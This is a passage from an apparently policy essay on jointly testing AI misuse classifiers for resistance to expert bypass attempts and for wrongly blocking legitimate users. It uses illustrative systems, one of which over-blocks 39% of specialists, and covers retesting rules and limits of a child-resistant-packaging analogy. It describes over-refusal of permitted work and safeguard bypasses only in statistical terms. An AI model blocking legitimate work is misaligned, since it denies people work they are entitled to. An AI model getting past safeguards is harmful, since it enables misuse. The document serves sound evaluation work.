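| Outcome | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Balanced passes narrowly. It stopped 16 specialists, so even a system that meets every requirement will frustrate some people with legitimate work.

Lenient has the best results for legitimate users and would come first in a test of over-refusal alone. But 4 of the 60 experts bypassed it without help, and 19 of 60 did so once they had seen the known methods. Lenient might therefore look fairly safe until somebody published a bypass.

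Strict has the best misuse resistance and would come first in a test that used only attackers. But it wrongly blocks 0.32% of ordinary requests, more than three times the permitted rate. At that rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day would wrongly block about 32,000 of them.

Lopsided's flaw is the hardest to detect from the figures companies usually publish. Its false positive rate on ordinary requests is 0.04%, close to Balanced's 0.035%, and it resists attackers slightly better. Yet it stopped 39% of the specialists. If specialists send one in every 2,000 requests, the general panel contains only about ten of their requests. Blocking four adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate, which hardly anyone would notice.

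The results for each group show what went wrong. Suppose Lopsided stopped 104 of the 150 high-impact tasks and 14 of the 150 mixed ones. The developer might have intended this, and it could be a reasonable policy if the high-impact tasks are the most dangerous. But the developer then has a product for the general public that doesn't serve biologists, and it should say so.

Lowering Lopsided's threshold would only make it stricter. Raising the threshold might unblock some specialists, but it could also make Lopsided as permissive as Lenient. The developer would do better to train the classifier on more examples of specialist work, or to give more specialists verified access, and then repeat the test.

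### When to test again

A pass applies only to the version that was tested. AI Security Institute researchers recommend regular reassessment because people keep developing new bypasses, and NIST suggests attacking a system again after adding safeguards. Under the European Commission's code, developers assess large-scale risks throughout a model's life. An update can also block more legitimate users, so the retest has to include them.

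After any change to the frozen parts, the organizers repeat the automated tests with new requests, because the developer could have trained the system on the old ones. They repeat the tests with people when the developer introduces a new model or classifier, or changes the subjects the classifier covers. They also repeat these tests every six months, even if nothing has changed, because attackers improve.

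Emergency fixes need an exception. Suppose somebody publishes a bypass of Balanced, and the developer trains the classifier to block it. The developer can release the fix immediately but has to repeat the automated tests within a week. If those tests show that false blocks in the general panel have risen from 7 to 31, the fix stays in place and the developer has 60 days to get back under the limit. Retesting only the published bypass would have shown that the fix worked but missed the increase in false blocks.

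### Where the comparison with packaging breaks down

A child-resistant cap works because adults can do things that most young children can't. But an attacker and a professional may have the same abilities and send the same request, in which case a classifier that sees only the request can't tell them apart.

This puts a limit on what such a classifier can achieve. Suppose that a share *s* of harmful requests look exactly like requests that make up a share *t* of specialists' work. If the permitted miss rate is *m*, and *m* is smaller than *s*, then even a classifier that is perfect on everything else has to accept

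share of specialists' requests blocked ≥ *t*(1 − *m*/*s*)

If *s* is 30%, *t* is 20% and *m* is 5%, the classifier has to block at least 17% of specialists' requests. Better training can't reduce this figure, because there is no difference between the two kinds of request for it to learn.

Although this is a serious objection to expecting every classifier to pass, testing both sides is still useful. The joint test covers the whole system, including checks on who is asking, and those checks can distinguish professionals from attackers when the wording of their requests doesn't. If no available check can separate the two groups, no design will pass. The developer then knows that it must choose between blocking professionals and helping some attackers, a choice that a one-sided test would have hidden.

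Unlike children, attackers can also plan for weeks, write programs to try thousands of combinations and publish instructions for others. The packaging test includes only a little of this, by letting children watch each other and giving them a demonstration. The joint test goes further by using paid experts, automated tools and people who already know the best methods, but it still has a fixed budget, which real attackers don't.

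A safeguard that passes may therefore still be beaten. Even if only 1% of capable attackers could beat it with the test's budget, at least one would probably succeed once 100 had tried, and could then share the method. The test is more useful for comparing systems and rejecting weak ones than for predicting whether an attack will happen, so developers still need to watch for misuse after release.

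The packaging pass marks are also too lenient for a safeguard against biological weapons, where one failure could kill a great many people. Regulators can tolerate a bottle that 15% to 20% of young children manage to open, since most children never try and each failure endangers one household.

A safeguard test can copy the structure of the packaging test without copying its numbers. The illustrative marks are already much stricter on attackers than the packaging test's, and regulators could make them even stricter. NIST recommends a larger margin of safety for risks that are more severe or less certain. Regulators might also decide that preventing a pandemic is worth stopping more than 10% of specialists. They could well be right, but they should set the higher limit openly and check that the safeguard stays within it.

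Even with stricter marks, tests with people can't demonstrate very low failure rates. To show that fewer than 0.1% of expert attackers would succeed, about 3,000 of them would have to try and fail. At 20 hours each, that would take 60,000 hours. For weapons that could cause mass casualties, passing the joint test should therefore be a minimum requirement. The case for release also needs other evidence, such as how much the model would help an attacker and whether suppliers would refuse to sell the necessary materials.

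Finally, a developer can change a model overnight for every user, and outsiders may not notice. Packaging has a milder version of this problem, since a manufacturer can change its plastic or supplier after a test. The rule on retesting covers only changes that the developer announces. To detect others, the outside organization could send a fresh set of harmful and harmless requests every month from ordinary accounts, and investigate if the results shifted. Central control also makes repairs easier, because a developer can fix the safeguard for every user at once, while a manufacturer can't fix bottles already in people's homes.

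Neither retesting nor central repair works for models that anyone can download and alter. A pass would apply only to the original copy, so the testers would need to try to remove the safeguards first and then attack the altered versions.
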